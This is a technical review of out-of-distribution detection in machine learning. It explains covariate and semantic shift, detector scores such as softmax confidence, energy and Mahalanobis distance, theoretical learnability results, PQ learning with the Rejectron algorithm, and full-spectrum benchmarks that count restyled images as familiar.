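# Covariate Shift and Semantic Shift as Triggers for Refusing Unfamiliar Inputs

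## What counts as unfamiliar, and how a system refuses it

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike a machine learning model's training data, so that the system can decline to answer or pass the input to a person. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign every picture to one class from a fixed list. Given a picture of something outside that list, a classifier still returns the highest-scoring class, often with high confidence, because it has no built-in way to answer "none of these". A novelty detector adds a score for how unfamiliar the input is, and the system abstains, or refuses, when that score is too high. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the field's name to a 2016 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel.

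An input can differ from the training data in more than one way. For a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and cars, an ordinary photograph of a dog is in-distribution (ID). A pencil sketch of a dog looks nothing like the training photographs, but "dog" is still the correct label, so the sketch is a restyled input, or covariate-shifted ID. A photograph of a wolf looks very much like the training data, but neither label is correct, so it is out-of-distribution (OOD). It is near-OOD because a wolf is hard to tell from a dog. A scanned page of text is far-OOD because it has no correct label and looks like nothing in the training set.

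In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) use these same four groups, but they separate near from far differently depending on the dataset. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, they sorted by content, counting other pictures of objects as near and digits, textures and scenery as far. For ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand varied classes, they judged meaning too ambiguous a guide and sorted the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. In ImageNet results, "near-OOD" therefore refers primarily to how hard a test set is for detectors, rather than to what its pictures show.

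### Two kinds of shift

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define covariate shift as a change in P(x) between training and use while P(y|x) stays the same. Semantic shift occurs when the new data and the training data share no labels. The sketched dog is an example of covariate shift, and the wolf is an example of semantic shift.

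*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines semantic shift differently, as a change in P(y|x). Its example, a fox shown to a classifier of dogs and cats, counts as semantic shift under both definitions. But this definition also covers cases with no new class, such as a spam filter whose users change their minds about what spam is. The messages look the same as before, so a detector that examines only the input cannot detect the shift.

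Covariate shift is an older statistical term that, in its strict form, requires P(y|x) to stay fixed when the distribution of inputs changes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) explains that under this assumption, an engineer can estimate performance in a new setting by weighting each training example by how much more common it is there. The estimate becomes unstable, with very large or even infinite variance, unless the two distributions are close. The paper also calls the assumption "very strong" and untestable. For example, a training set without sketches contains no evidence about which labels go with sketches, so the confidence that a dog sketch should still be labeled "dog" comes from people looking at the picture.

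Benchmarks do not follow the strict definition of covariate shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2021 survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, lists adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), changes of domain and changes of style as covariate shifts. In work on images, the term has come to mean almost any change of style or quality that does not change the label a person would give the image.

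### A score and a threshold

The detector computes a score S(x) for the input, and the system refuses the input if S(x) reaches a threshold λ. Designers usually set λ using familiar data alone, for instance so that the system accepts 95% of held-out ID images. Because the decision depends on this single score, the system can accept the sketched dog and refuse the wolf only if the sketch scores lower.

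The simplest score comes from the classifier's own confidence. The network's last layer produces a number for each class, the logit zₖ, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as a measure of familiarity. The absolute value of the MSP means little, because the paper's classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. A threshold can still be useful because it relies only on the order of the scores, and real digits tended to score higher than noise.

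Softmax throws something away, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose the dog-and-car classifier gives one picture logits of 12 and 2, and another 7 and −3. Confidence is 99.995% for both. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level, the energy:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(zₖ)

The two pictures then get energies of about −12 and −7, and the lower one counts as more familiar. The paper gives a similar real example, in which a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number got confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Over six sets of new-class images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones, energy cut the share of new images wrongly accepted from 51% to 33% on average. However, it ranked images less well than MSP did on pictures of textures.

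Liu and colleagues argue for energy on the grounds that training lowers it on the training data, so that it follows the density of the inputs, P(x). That property is useful for finding rare inputs. It is more doubtful for telling the dog sketch from the wolf, because P(x) contains no labels and sketches are rare among photographs whatever they depict.

A different family of scores measures distance. Just before the logits, the network represents each image as a long list of numbers, its features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean feature vector μ of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ shared by all of them. They then scored an image by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

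(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

The matrix stretches the space so that a departure counts for more in directions where the training data vary little. With a CIFAR-10 network and house numbers as the new class, MSP detected 32% of the new images at the 95% setting, and the plain distance detected 55%. The distance's figure rose to 96% when Lee and colleagues also nudged each input towards its nearest class and combined distances from several layers of the network. Early layers often separated the groups better than the last one. Since early layers respond largely to edges, colour and texture, some of that success probably came from how the new images looked rather than what they showed.

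The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) dropped this assumption in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They scale every feature vector to length one and score a new image by its distance to the k-th nearest training image. Other detectors model the density of the data directly or measure how well a second network can reconstruct the input, but most of the detectors in the comparisons of appearance and meaning use confidence, energy or distance.

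### Reading the numbers

Two metrics summarise most experiments. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random ID input, and random scoring gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose twenty familiar photographs of dogs and cars get unfamiliarity scores of 1 to 20, one at each whole number, and five photographs of wolves and other new animals get 10.5, 15.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. Of the 100 possible pairs of one new and one familiar photograph, the new one scores higher in 10 + 15 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 83, so AUROC is 83%. To accept 95% of the familiar photographs, the system must refuse only scores above 19. It then accepts three of the five new animals, so FPR95 is 60% despite the fairly high AUROC.

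If the system is also given five sketches of dogs, with scores of 21, 22, 23, 24 and 24.5, it refuses them all. Neither figure changes, because the sketches were not part of the test. If they are counted as familiar, as in the "full-spectrum" benchmarks, AUROC falls to 74%. When the new animals are compared with the sketches alone, the system ranks the animal as less familiar than the sketch in only 10 of 25 pairs, or 40%, which is worse than chance.

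Papers also differ on which group they call positive, which changes what counts as a false positive. Liu and colleagues treat familiar inputs as positive, which gives the FPR95 above. Lee and colleagues do the same but report the complement of FPR95, the share of new inputs refused. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs refused when the detector catches 95% of the new ones. In the example, catching 95% of five animals means catching all five, so the threshold has to drop to 10.5 and the system refuses ten of the twenty ordinary photographs. The same scores therefore give an FPR95 of 60% under the first convention and 50% under the second. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC does not depend on this choice, since swapping the groups and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged. The choice does affect the area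 under the precision-recall curve, another common measure.

### The task draws the line

The wolf was a new class because the classifier's labels were "dog" and "car". The *ImageNet-OOD* paper shows that labels may not be enough to decide whether an input belongs to a new class. In its example, a classifier trained to tell dogs from vehicles receives a picture of a cat. The cat is new according to the labels, but the network may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and under that rule the cat is an animal of a kind missing from the training set. Yang and colleagues call this a "semantically-grounded covariate shift". Dog versus vehicle and animal versus vehicle both fit the training data perfectly, so the data can't determine which rule the detector should follow.

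The researchers had to decide what counted as unfamiliar when they assembled their own test images. They used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific. For each ImageNet class, they identified the broadest category the network could be using without confusing it with another class, and left out candidate images that fell inside that category. They also left out pairs that people cannot reliably tell apart in a photograph, such as a viola and a violin.

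Restyling also preserves an image's label only up to a point. ImageNet-C, a standard set of artificially damaged images, applies blur, noise and similar corruptions at several levels of severity, and each image keeps the label of the original photograph. This is reasonable when the damage is mild. If the blur is strong enough to erase a dog, however, the label "dog" describes only the original photograph, and nobody could infer it from the damaged one. P(y|x) has changed, and the system should refuse the image even though the benchmark may still count it as familiar.

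Formal definitions do not settle what counts as unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues define a distribution as out-of-distribution (OOD) if nearly all of its probability lies on combinations of inputs and labels that have almost no probability under the training distribution. By this definition, cars are OOD for a training set of animals, and dog sketches are OOD for a training set that has only photographs. Yet the same paper counts restyled dogs as in-distribution because "dog" is on the list of labels, which someone chose with a purpose in mind.

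The survey of generalized OOD detection makes purpose explicit. In one of its definitions, OOD inputs are those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". For an ordinary image classifier that means new classes. For a game-playing system tied to one environment, or a medical classifier whose operators want it to be very conservative, it can mean any departure from the training data, and refusing a familiar organ because the scanner is new would be correct behaviour. (Some researchers set the list of labels aside and ask instead whether the model is about to make a mistake.)

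### Neighbouring fields

Several research communities worked separately on versions of this problem, under different names. Yang and colleagues' survey brings five of these fields into one framework. It sorts them by which kind of shift counts as abnormal, whether the familiar data have one class or many, whether the system must also classify familiar inputs, and whether it receives all the data at once or trains first and receives new inputs later.

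| Field | Shift it flags | Also classifies familiar inputs? | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection, sensory | Covariate | No | Industrial inspection, forgery |
| Anomaly detection, semantic | Semantic | No | Crime surveillance |
| Novelty detection | Semantic | No | Planetary exploration, learning new classes |
| Open-set recognition | Semantic | Yes | Image classifiers in open settings |
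| OOD detection | Mainly semantic | Yes | Autonomous driving |
| Outlier detection | Either | No | Cleaning a data set |

Outlier detection differs from the other tasks because it searches a complete collection for unusual items and has no separate training stage. Sensory anomaly detection looks for changes in appearance. For example, an assembly-line inspector wants to find a scratched part even though it is still the same kind of part.

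According to the survey, open-set recognition and OOD detection address the same problem and differ mostly in how researchers test them. In open-set recognition, researchers usually split one data set by class, training on some classes and holding back the rest. In OOD detection, they treat one whole data set as familiar and others as new. A different data set usually has different cameras, framing and image quality as well as new classes, so a detector can score well on OOD detection tests by responding either to the new classes or to these other differences.

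### Why safety researchers wanted refusal

Two research agendas from 2016 argued for systems that act cautiously on atypical inputs. Amodei and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that meets office pets for the first time and washes them with soap, and a medical classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that no one reviews it. They wanted systems that often perform well on new data and, when they do not, detect this and act conservatively or ask a person. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, retold a parable about a network trained to separate Soviet from American tanks. All the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and the network had learned to tell them apart by brightness. A better system would detect that it had no examples of Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and ask. "Knows what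 it knows" learning, one formal model of this behavior, keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and answers only when they all agree, but in 2016 efficient algorithms existed only for simple sets of hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues also wanted "conservative" concepts that exclude edge cases, so that a machine told to make screwdrivers makes fairly average ones rather than tiny ones that technically qualify, and they suggested anomaly detection as an aid. Neither agenda distinguished changes in appearance from changes in meaning. The pets are a new class, while the Soviet tank under cloud is a familiar object in unfamiliar light, and both agendas would have the system stop and ask. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches particular causes of shift to particular safety problems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that a difference in distribution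 does not by itself establish failure, since the consequences depend on which features changed and how robust the system is to that change.

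## What theory says can be learned about novelty

Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from images that all show white strokes on a black background. A black 7 on white paper and a white letter A on black would both differ from the training data. People know that a 7 is still a 7 in any colour, but nothing in the images shows that shape is essential and colour is irrelevant. Every training image fits both the rule "familiar means a digit in any colour" and the rule "familiar means white strokes on black". The labels show which differences between digits matter, such as those between a 1 and a 7. They carry no information about colour because colour never varies, and collecting more images of the same kind would not change that.

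Even when the data are single numbers, knowing their full distribution doesn't determine which inputs to reject. Suppose a designer wants to accept 95% of the numbers drawn from a standard bell curve. The accepted set could be everything between −1.96 and 1.96, everything above −1.645, or everything except a thin band around zero. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that infinitely many such sets exist, so the designer needs some further principle for choosing one.

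### Density as a novelty score

The most common principle is to refuse inputs where the probability density p(x) is low. Density is probability per unit of length, or per unit of volume when an input consists of many numbers. A researcher trains a generative model to estimate the density and refuses any input whose estimate is below a threshold. This idea goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop.

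Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that using low density to detect unfamiliar inputs can fail badly. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and measured how many bits it needed to encode each colour value in an image, where fewer bits mean a higher density. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.46 bits on average, while images of house numbers, which were not in the training data, needed only 2.39. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so a typical house number had a density roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher densities to handwritten digits, and two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 photographs. For a simplified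 version of Glow, they explained the gap by the means and variances of the pixel values and the curvature of the model's density, which have little to do with what a picture shows.

Several researchers put such failures down to imperfect models. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a perfect model would not solve the problem, because density depends on the units in which someone records the data. If z is a new way of writing down x, and each value of x corresponds to exactly one value of z, then

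p(z) = p(x) / |dz/dx|

Density falls where the new scale spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. Suppose the brightness x of a pixel lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so that bright pixels are more common. Another camera might record x² or x⁴ instead. No information is lost, since anyone can recover x from either number, but the densities change:

| Recorded value | Density at a dark pixel (x = 0.1) | Density at a bright pixel (x = 0.9) |
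|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

On the original scale, the dark pixel looks more unusual. On the second, every pixel has the same density, so the score cannot distinguish them. On the third, the bright pixel looks more unusual, although the pixels have not changed.

The second row illustrates a general method. Replacing each value with the share of the data below it makes any continuous one-dimensional distribution uniform, and a similar construction works in higher dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, under mild conditions, some reversible recoding gives every point any chosen density, and it needs to alter only one coordinate. With two or more dimensions, a recoding can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution, so fixing that distribution in advance does not rule out such recodings.

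Classification does not depend on the choice of coordinates in this way. A rule that separates points inside a circle from points outside it has an equivalent in any other coordinate system, and a sufficiently flexible learner with unlimited data would find it. Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data and model capacity, a reversible recoding should not change which inputs count as anomalies either. Density scores do not meet this standard, because recoding can change which inputs have low density.

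A perfect density model can miss obvious anomalies even without deliberate recoding of the data. In one constructed example, nearly all of 15,625 generated pixels are shades of black, a few are white, and even fewer are one particular dark grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but the black pixels are spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger, so the two groups have equal density. A perfect density model would flag only the dark grey pixels, which are almost invisible next to the black ones.

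Le Lan and Dinh show that measuring density only on features that describe an image's content does not solve the problem, because someone can stretch or squeeze a scale for "number of legs" as easily as one for brightness. A detector that ignored colour completely could still rank new animals in an arbitrary order.

How much this matters in practice is disputed. Le Lan and Dinh concede that engineers rarely choose a representation to mislead a detector, though cameras and image formats recode images in ways that nobody chose with novelty in mind. The argument also assumes that the training distribution gives every possible input a density above zero. In a paper from the same period, Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath assume instead that familiar and new images never overlap. A perfect model would then give house numbers a density of zero, and Glow's failure would come from errors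 in its estimates after all. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes the two sets overlap.

Their preferred remedy is to divide p(x) by a second density that describes how anomalies are distributed. Recoding the data changes both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In the brightness example, if anomalous pixels are equally likely at every x, the ratio is 2x on all three scales. But the designer must now specify in advance what anomalies look like, which is information the training data did not contain.

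### When detection is learnable

Density is only one kind of score, so some other method might work even though density fails. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines this question using "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the standard theory of what an algorithm can learn from examples. The learner receives labelled examples from familiar classes only. At test time, an unknown share π of the inputs comes from new classes, and the learner has to refuse those and classify the rest. Detection is learnable if, as the training set grows, the learner's expected loss approaches that of the best rule available to it, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and new distributions under consideration.

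Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable for any nontrivial family of rules when the distributions of familiar and new inputs, and their proportions in the test data, are unrestricted. The obstacle is that familiar and new inputs can overlap. In the extreme case they have exactly the same distribution, like two species that look identical in photographs. Accepting everything then gives an error rate of π, the share of new inputs in the test data, and refusing everything gives 1 − π, so the better choice depends on whether π is more than half. The training set contains no new inputs, so enlarging it provides no information about π.

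In ordinary classification, a learner can succeed if its family of rules has a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Fang and colleagues prove that finite VC dimension does not guarantee success in novelty detection, even when familiar and new inputs never overlap. For neural networks, including those that use softmax or energy scores, they find that detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital images is finite, but it is 256³⁰⁷² even for small colour images like those in CIFAR-10, so the result offers little practical assurance.

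Detection can be learnable under stronger assumptions. If the familiar data can come from only a limited number of distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single rule does nearly as well as possible against every new distribution that might accompany it. Detection is also learnable, under suitable conditions, when a gap of at least some distance τ separates all familiar inputs from all new ones. The nearest-neighbour detector then approaches the best possible performance as data accumulate. Fang and colleagues define far-OOD by this gap and describe typical cases as differing from the training set in both label and style. Some near-OOD tasks probably involve overlap between familiar and new inputs and may not be learnable. Fang and colleagues leave a theory of near-OOD detection as an open question.

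These results concern error rates at a fixed threshold, whereas most experiments report AUROC. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to AUROC, which does not depend on π, in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. The impossibility results still hold when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data overlap and, under some conditions, when they don't. They conclude that we should not expect any detector to work in every setting.

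Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of success. Under the usual definition, which they call uniform learnability, one sample size has to be enough for every distribution allowed. Under non-uniform learnability, harder distributions may need more data. They assume that some perfect rule exists and ask what else is needed:

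| What the designer may assume | Sample size may vary | One sample size for all |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and new inputs never coincide | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Only if the familiar inputs have a known maximum spread |
| They never coincide, and the density of one group changes no faster than a known rate | Yes | Only if the familiar inputs have a known maximum spread |
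| They never coincide, and the familiar inputs fill a convex region with a continuous distribution | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The counterexample is a family of rules, each of which accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. The family has a VC dimension of only 1, but no finite sample is enough to identify the excluded number, and all the new inputs may equal it. The third row is relevant to near-OOD inputs because it shows that detection can succeed without a gap if the density has no sudden spikes.

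The algorithm behind the second row draws a ball of radius τ around each training example, accepts anything inside a ball and refuses everything else. By assumption, no new input lies within τ of a familiar one, so the algorithm never accepts a new input. With enough data, the balls cover nearly all familiar inputs. If the digit reader measured distance pixel by pixel, however, the black 7 on white would be about as far from the white 7s as an image can be, and the algorithm would refuse it. A white letter A could lie much closer, which would violate the assumption behind the guarantee. The gap between new and familiar inputs would have to exist in a space where distance reflects differences in meaning. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a suitably trained network may provide such a space, though some researchers argue that classifiers never learn the features needed to spot new classes.

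These theorems assume that every test input comes from either the training distribution or the new one. A restyled input such as the black 7 comes from neither, so a detector could satisfy every guarantee in the table and still refuse all black digits.

### PQ learning

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, studied covariate shift directly. In their model, called PQ learning, training inputs come from a distribution P and test inputs from any other distribution Q. The learner receives labelled examples from P, unlabelled examples from Q, and a family of possible labelling rules with a finite VC dimension. One rule in the family gives the correct label for every input from both distributions. The learner has to produce a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it, and it refuses everything outside that set. With high probability, it must meet two requirements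 for a chosen tolerance ε:

- Among inputs from Q, the share that it accepts and gets wrong is small.
- Among inputs from P, the share that it refuses is small.

The pair has to total at most ε. Either requirement would be easy to meet alone, by refusing everything or by refusing nothing.

Suppose a learner must say whether a number lies inside an unknown interval. Its training set covers the whole numbers from 1 to 50, with 1 to 30 labelled "outside" and 31 to 50 labelled "inside". The interval must therefore start at 31, but it could end at 50, 60 or 1,000. If 70 appears often in the test data, the learner must abstain on it, because some of these intervals include 70 and others do not. It can safely answer "outside" for −20, because every interval that fits the training data excludes that number. Both numbers are well outside the training range, so distance alone does not determine when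 to refuse.

The algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, Rejectron, searches for such disagreements:

1. It trains a classifier h on the labelled data. Here h might be the interval from 31 to 50.
2. It looks for another rule in the family that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If the disagreement covers more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, it refuses every input on which the two rules differ and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops.

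Suppose 60% of the test numbers lie between 1 and 50 and the rest between 51 and 90. The interval from 31 to 90 fits the training data and disagrees with h on 40% of the test numbers, so Rejectron refuses 51 to 90. No remaining rule disagrees with h on an accepted test number, so the algorithm stops. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Step 2 needs only an ordinary learning routine that minimises errors. Rejectron gives it the accepted test examples with the opposite of h's labels and the training examples with h's labels, weighting each training example so heavily that an error on it outweighs any gain on the test examples.

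The correct rule is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted test inputs, the correct rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Every candidate agrees with h on the training set, so Rejectron refuses no training example and, by a standard generalisation argument, few new examples from P.

The guarantee covers typical inputs from Q, not every possible input. In the example, both of Rejectron's intervals exclude 95, so it would answer "outside" there and could be wrong. This does not break the guarantee, because numbers that high are rare or absent in Q. The learner needs test examples because, without them, an adversary could find one input that the classifier gets wrong and submit it thousands of times.

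The bounds are fairly weak for moderate amounts of data. For intervals, with 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the learner refuses at most 13% of training-like inputs and accepts but misclassifies at most 26% of test inputs. With a million of each, the figures are about 1.5% and 3%. The bound shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of examples, compared with d/n for ordinary learning without a shift. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no PQ learner can improve on this rate in general.

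Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, recovered the faster rate by assigning a fixed loss to each refusal instead of limiting refusals on P. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses refusals to minimise the largest loss that could result if any one of those rules were true. If a refusal counts a tenth as much as an error and 10% of test inputs lie where there are no training data, the shift adds at most about 0.01 to the average loss. They also explain why a learner should not refuse whenever the training data leave a label undetermined. If a training set contains no number inside the interval, a tiny interval could fit around any unseen point, so this policy would refuse every unseen point, even with no shift.

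### What the guarantee permits

PQ learning limits refusals on inputs from P but cannot limit them in the same way on Q, since Q may contain only numbers above 50. The refusal rate on Q is at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common. In the number-line example the distance is about 0.4, matching the 40% of test numbers that Rejectron refuses. If a digit reader trained on white digits receives only black ones, the distance is 1, and it may refuse every image without violating the guarantee. The distance would also be 1 if the test set contained only letters. It measures how much the inputs have changed, without using labels.

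A tighter bound limits refusals of restyled inputs that were rare in training but present. If such inputs are at most Λ times as common in Q as in P, refusals of them make up a share of Q that is at most Λ times the refusal rate on P. For example, if a style becomes twenty times more common after training and the system refuses 0.1% of training-like inputs, refusals in that style make up at most 2% of the test data. The bound does not cover styles with no training examples.

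Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters and tested them on an equal mixture of lower-case letters and capitals. The capitals belonged to the same classes, so "A" and "a" had the same correct label. A simplified version of their method, which trains a second model to tell training inputs from test inputs, refused mostly capitals and made few errors on the letters it accepted. SelectiveNet, an earlier method that does not use test examples, refused 46% of the mixture and mislabelled 0.8% of the letters it accepted. Refusing a capital counts as a success in this experiment because the classifier had never learned capitals, but it would count as a false alarm in a benchmark that treats every "A" as familiar.

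The method can answer on restyled inputs. It answered at −20 because the family contained only intervals, and every interval that fitted the data gave the same label there. A digit classifier would answer on black digits for the same reason if none of its possible rules depended on colour. Choosing the family means assuming which differences matter, much as choosing the second density does in Le Lan and Dinh's ratio. A very flexible family, such as large neural networks, probably includes some rules that depend on colour and some that do not, and their disagreement would lead to refusals.

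These refusals can also affect some groups of people more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of commercial systems that classify gender from photographs. These systems are far less accurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because most of their training faces were light-skinned. For such situations, they advise against PQ learning and recommend collecting more varied data or, in some cases, not using machine learning.

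A new class breaks the other main assumption, that one rule from a known family labels both training and test inputs correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues use COVID-19 as an example of covariate shift: a classifier trained before 2019 to separate normal from abnormal lung scans had no COVID-19 scans in its training data, but "abnormal" is still a correct label for them. If the classifier had to name the disease, none of its labels would be correct. Rejectron might still refuse the scan if rules that fit the training data disagreed about it. But if those rules all gave the scan the same known disease label, Rejectron would accept it and give the wrong answer. On the number line, if −20 turned out to belong to some third category, the learner would still confidently answer "outside".

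### Faster and more tolerant algorithms

Rejectron relies on a routine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any data set, which can take an impractical amount of time even for simple families of rules. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) weakens this requirement. Its algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, separates inputs by the label that the classifier gives them. Within each group, it trains models to recognise inputs that clearly come from the test set, and refuses those. The models only have to avoid one kind of mistake, flagging training-like inputs, and Kalai and Kanade prove that PQ learning is exactly as hard as this one-sided task. The task is still believed to take a very long time for linear rules when the training distribution is unrestricted.

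*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) made further progress by assuming a convenient training distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions. For linear rules, earlier PQ algorithms took time exponential in some power of the number of input features. The new algorithm takes polynomial time for any fixed tolerance, although the exponent grows as the tolerance shrinks. The paper gives similar results for decision trees and some other families.

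The algorithm searches for polynomials of the input features whose average square is much larger on the test data than on the training data. Suppose a brightness feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in training, and a new scanner gives readings of 10 for a tenth of the test images. The average square rises from 1 to about 10.9. The algorithm sets a cut-off above which nearly all inputs must be outliers, refuses those inputs, and repeats the search. In this case it would refuse the new scanner's images regardless of what the images showed.

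Goel and colleagues also improved a related approach, in which a learner may refuse an entire test set if it detects a shift. Earlier algorithms could refuse everything because of a shift much smaller than the tolerated error. The new ones accept the test set when its total variation distance from the training data is moderate, roughly in proportion to that error. A mild change of appearance therefore need no longer cause the learner to refuse the whole set, but mildness is still measured by the distance between distributions.

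Their analysis also covers cases where no rule is perfect. The bound on error then grows with λ, the lowest combined error that any single rule in the family achieves on the training and test data. If a fifth of the test inputs belong to a new class, and any label for them counts as an error, λ is at least 0.2. The learner cannot measure λ because the test examples have no labels.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended PQ learning from single predictions to sequences of actions. A system learns to imitate an expert, such as a driver, from recordings of what the expert saw and did in a training environment. It also has recordings from the test environment, but only of what the expert saw, such as dashcam footage without the steering commands. The system must rarely stop in the training environment, and it must do nearly as well as the expert in the test environment until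 it stops.

The algorithm SeqRejectron picks one policy that fits the recorded actions and a small set of "validators", other policies that also fit them. It follows the first policy while all the validators agree with it and stops at the first disagreement. It can miss an error if the correct policy departs from the chosen one before any validator does. If 99 validators and one further policy are drawn at random from the same pool, each is equally likely to depart first, so the further policy departs before all the validators at most 1% of the time. A result from game theory turns this into a guarantee against every policy that fits the recordings, including the expert's. The number of validators does not depend on how long the task lasts or how many policies are possible. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would need data that grows with the square of the task's length.

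Goel and colleagues also cover experts who fall outside the assumed family or behave differently in the two environments. Their guarantees weaken gradually as the mismatch grows. The limit on stopping still applies only to the training environment, so a car trained on dry roads could meet both requirements by pulling over whenever it snows, even where it would have driven correctly.

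## Benchmarks that count restyled images as familiar

A learner can meet every guarantee in the theory above and still refuse all restyled inputs. For a long time, benchmarks would not have exposed the problem either, because researchers usually left restyled images out of their tests or counted them as OOD. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, objected that this contradicts the main goal of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data. They built three benchmarks in which a restyled image of a known class counts as familiar:

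| | DIGITS | OBJECTS | COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (ten classes of object) | BIMCV (chest X-rays, with or without COVID-19) |
| Restyled images of known classes | USPS (scanned postal digits), SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10-C (damaged copies), ImageNet-10 (the same classes from another source) | ActMed and Hannover (chest X-rays from other sources) |
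| Near-OOD | notMNIST (printed letters), FashionMNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (other objects) | Bone X-rays, CT scans |
| Far-OOD | Texture, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, Places365 (scenery) | MNIST, FashionMNIST, Texture, CIFAR-100-C | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Texture, Tiny-ImageNet |

Images of house numbers are a new class for a CIFAR-10 classifier, but the DIGITS benchmark counts them as familiar because they show digits that its classifier knows.

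### Digits and letters

The largest change came on DIGITS. When only ordinary MNIST digits counted as familiar, the energy score separated them from notMNIST letters almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.67%. When Yang and colleagues also counted the postal digits and house numbers as familiar, its AUROC fell to 25.49%. The AUROC for MSP fell from 88.77% to 32.54%. The AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance fell much less, from 88.44% to 79.10%, though the researchers had tuned that method on 1,000 notMNIST images, which may have helped.

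The AUROC for a mixed group is the average over its members, so we can estimate energy's AUROC on the restyled digits alone. They make up 35,330 of the 45,330 familiar test images, or 78%. If each image counts equally, energy ranked a letter as less familiar than a restyled digit in only about 4% or 5% of pairs. No threshold could then accept most of the restyled digits and refuse most of the letters. A threshold that accepted 95% of the MNIST digits let through fewer than 2% of the letters but would have refused nearly all the restyled digits. To accept 95% of the whole familiar group, the detector had to accept 99.99% of the letters.

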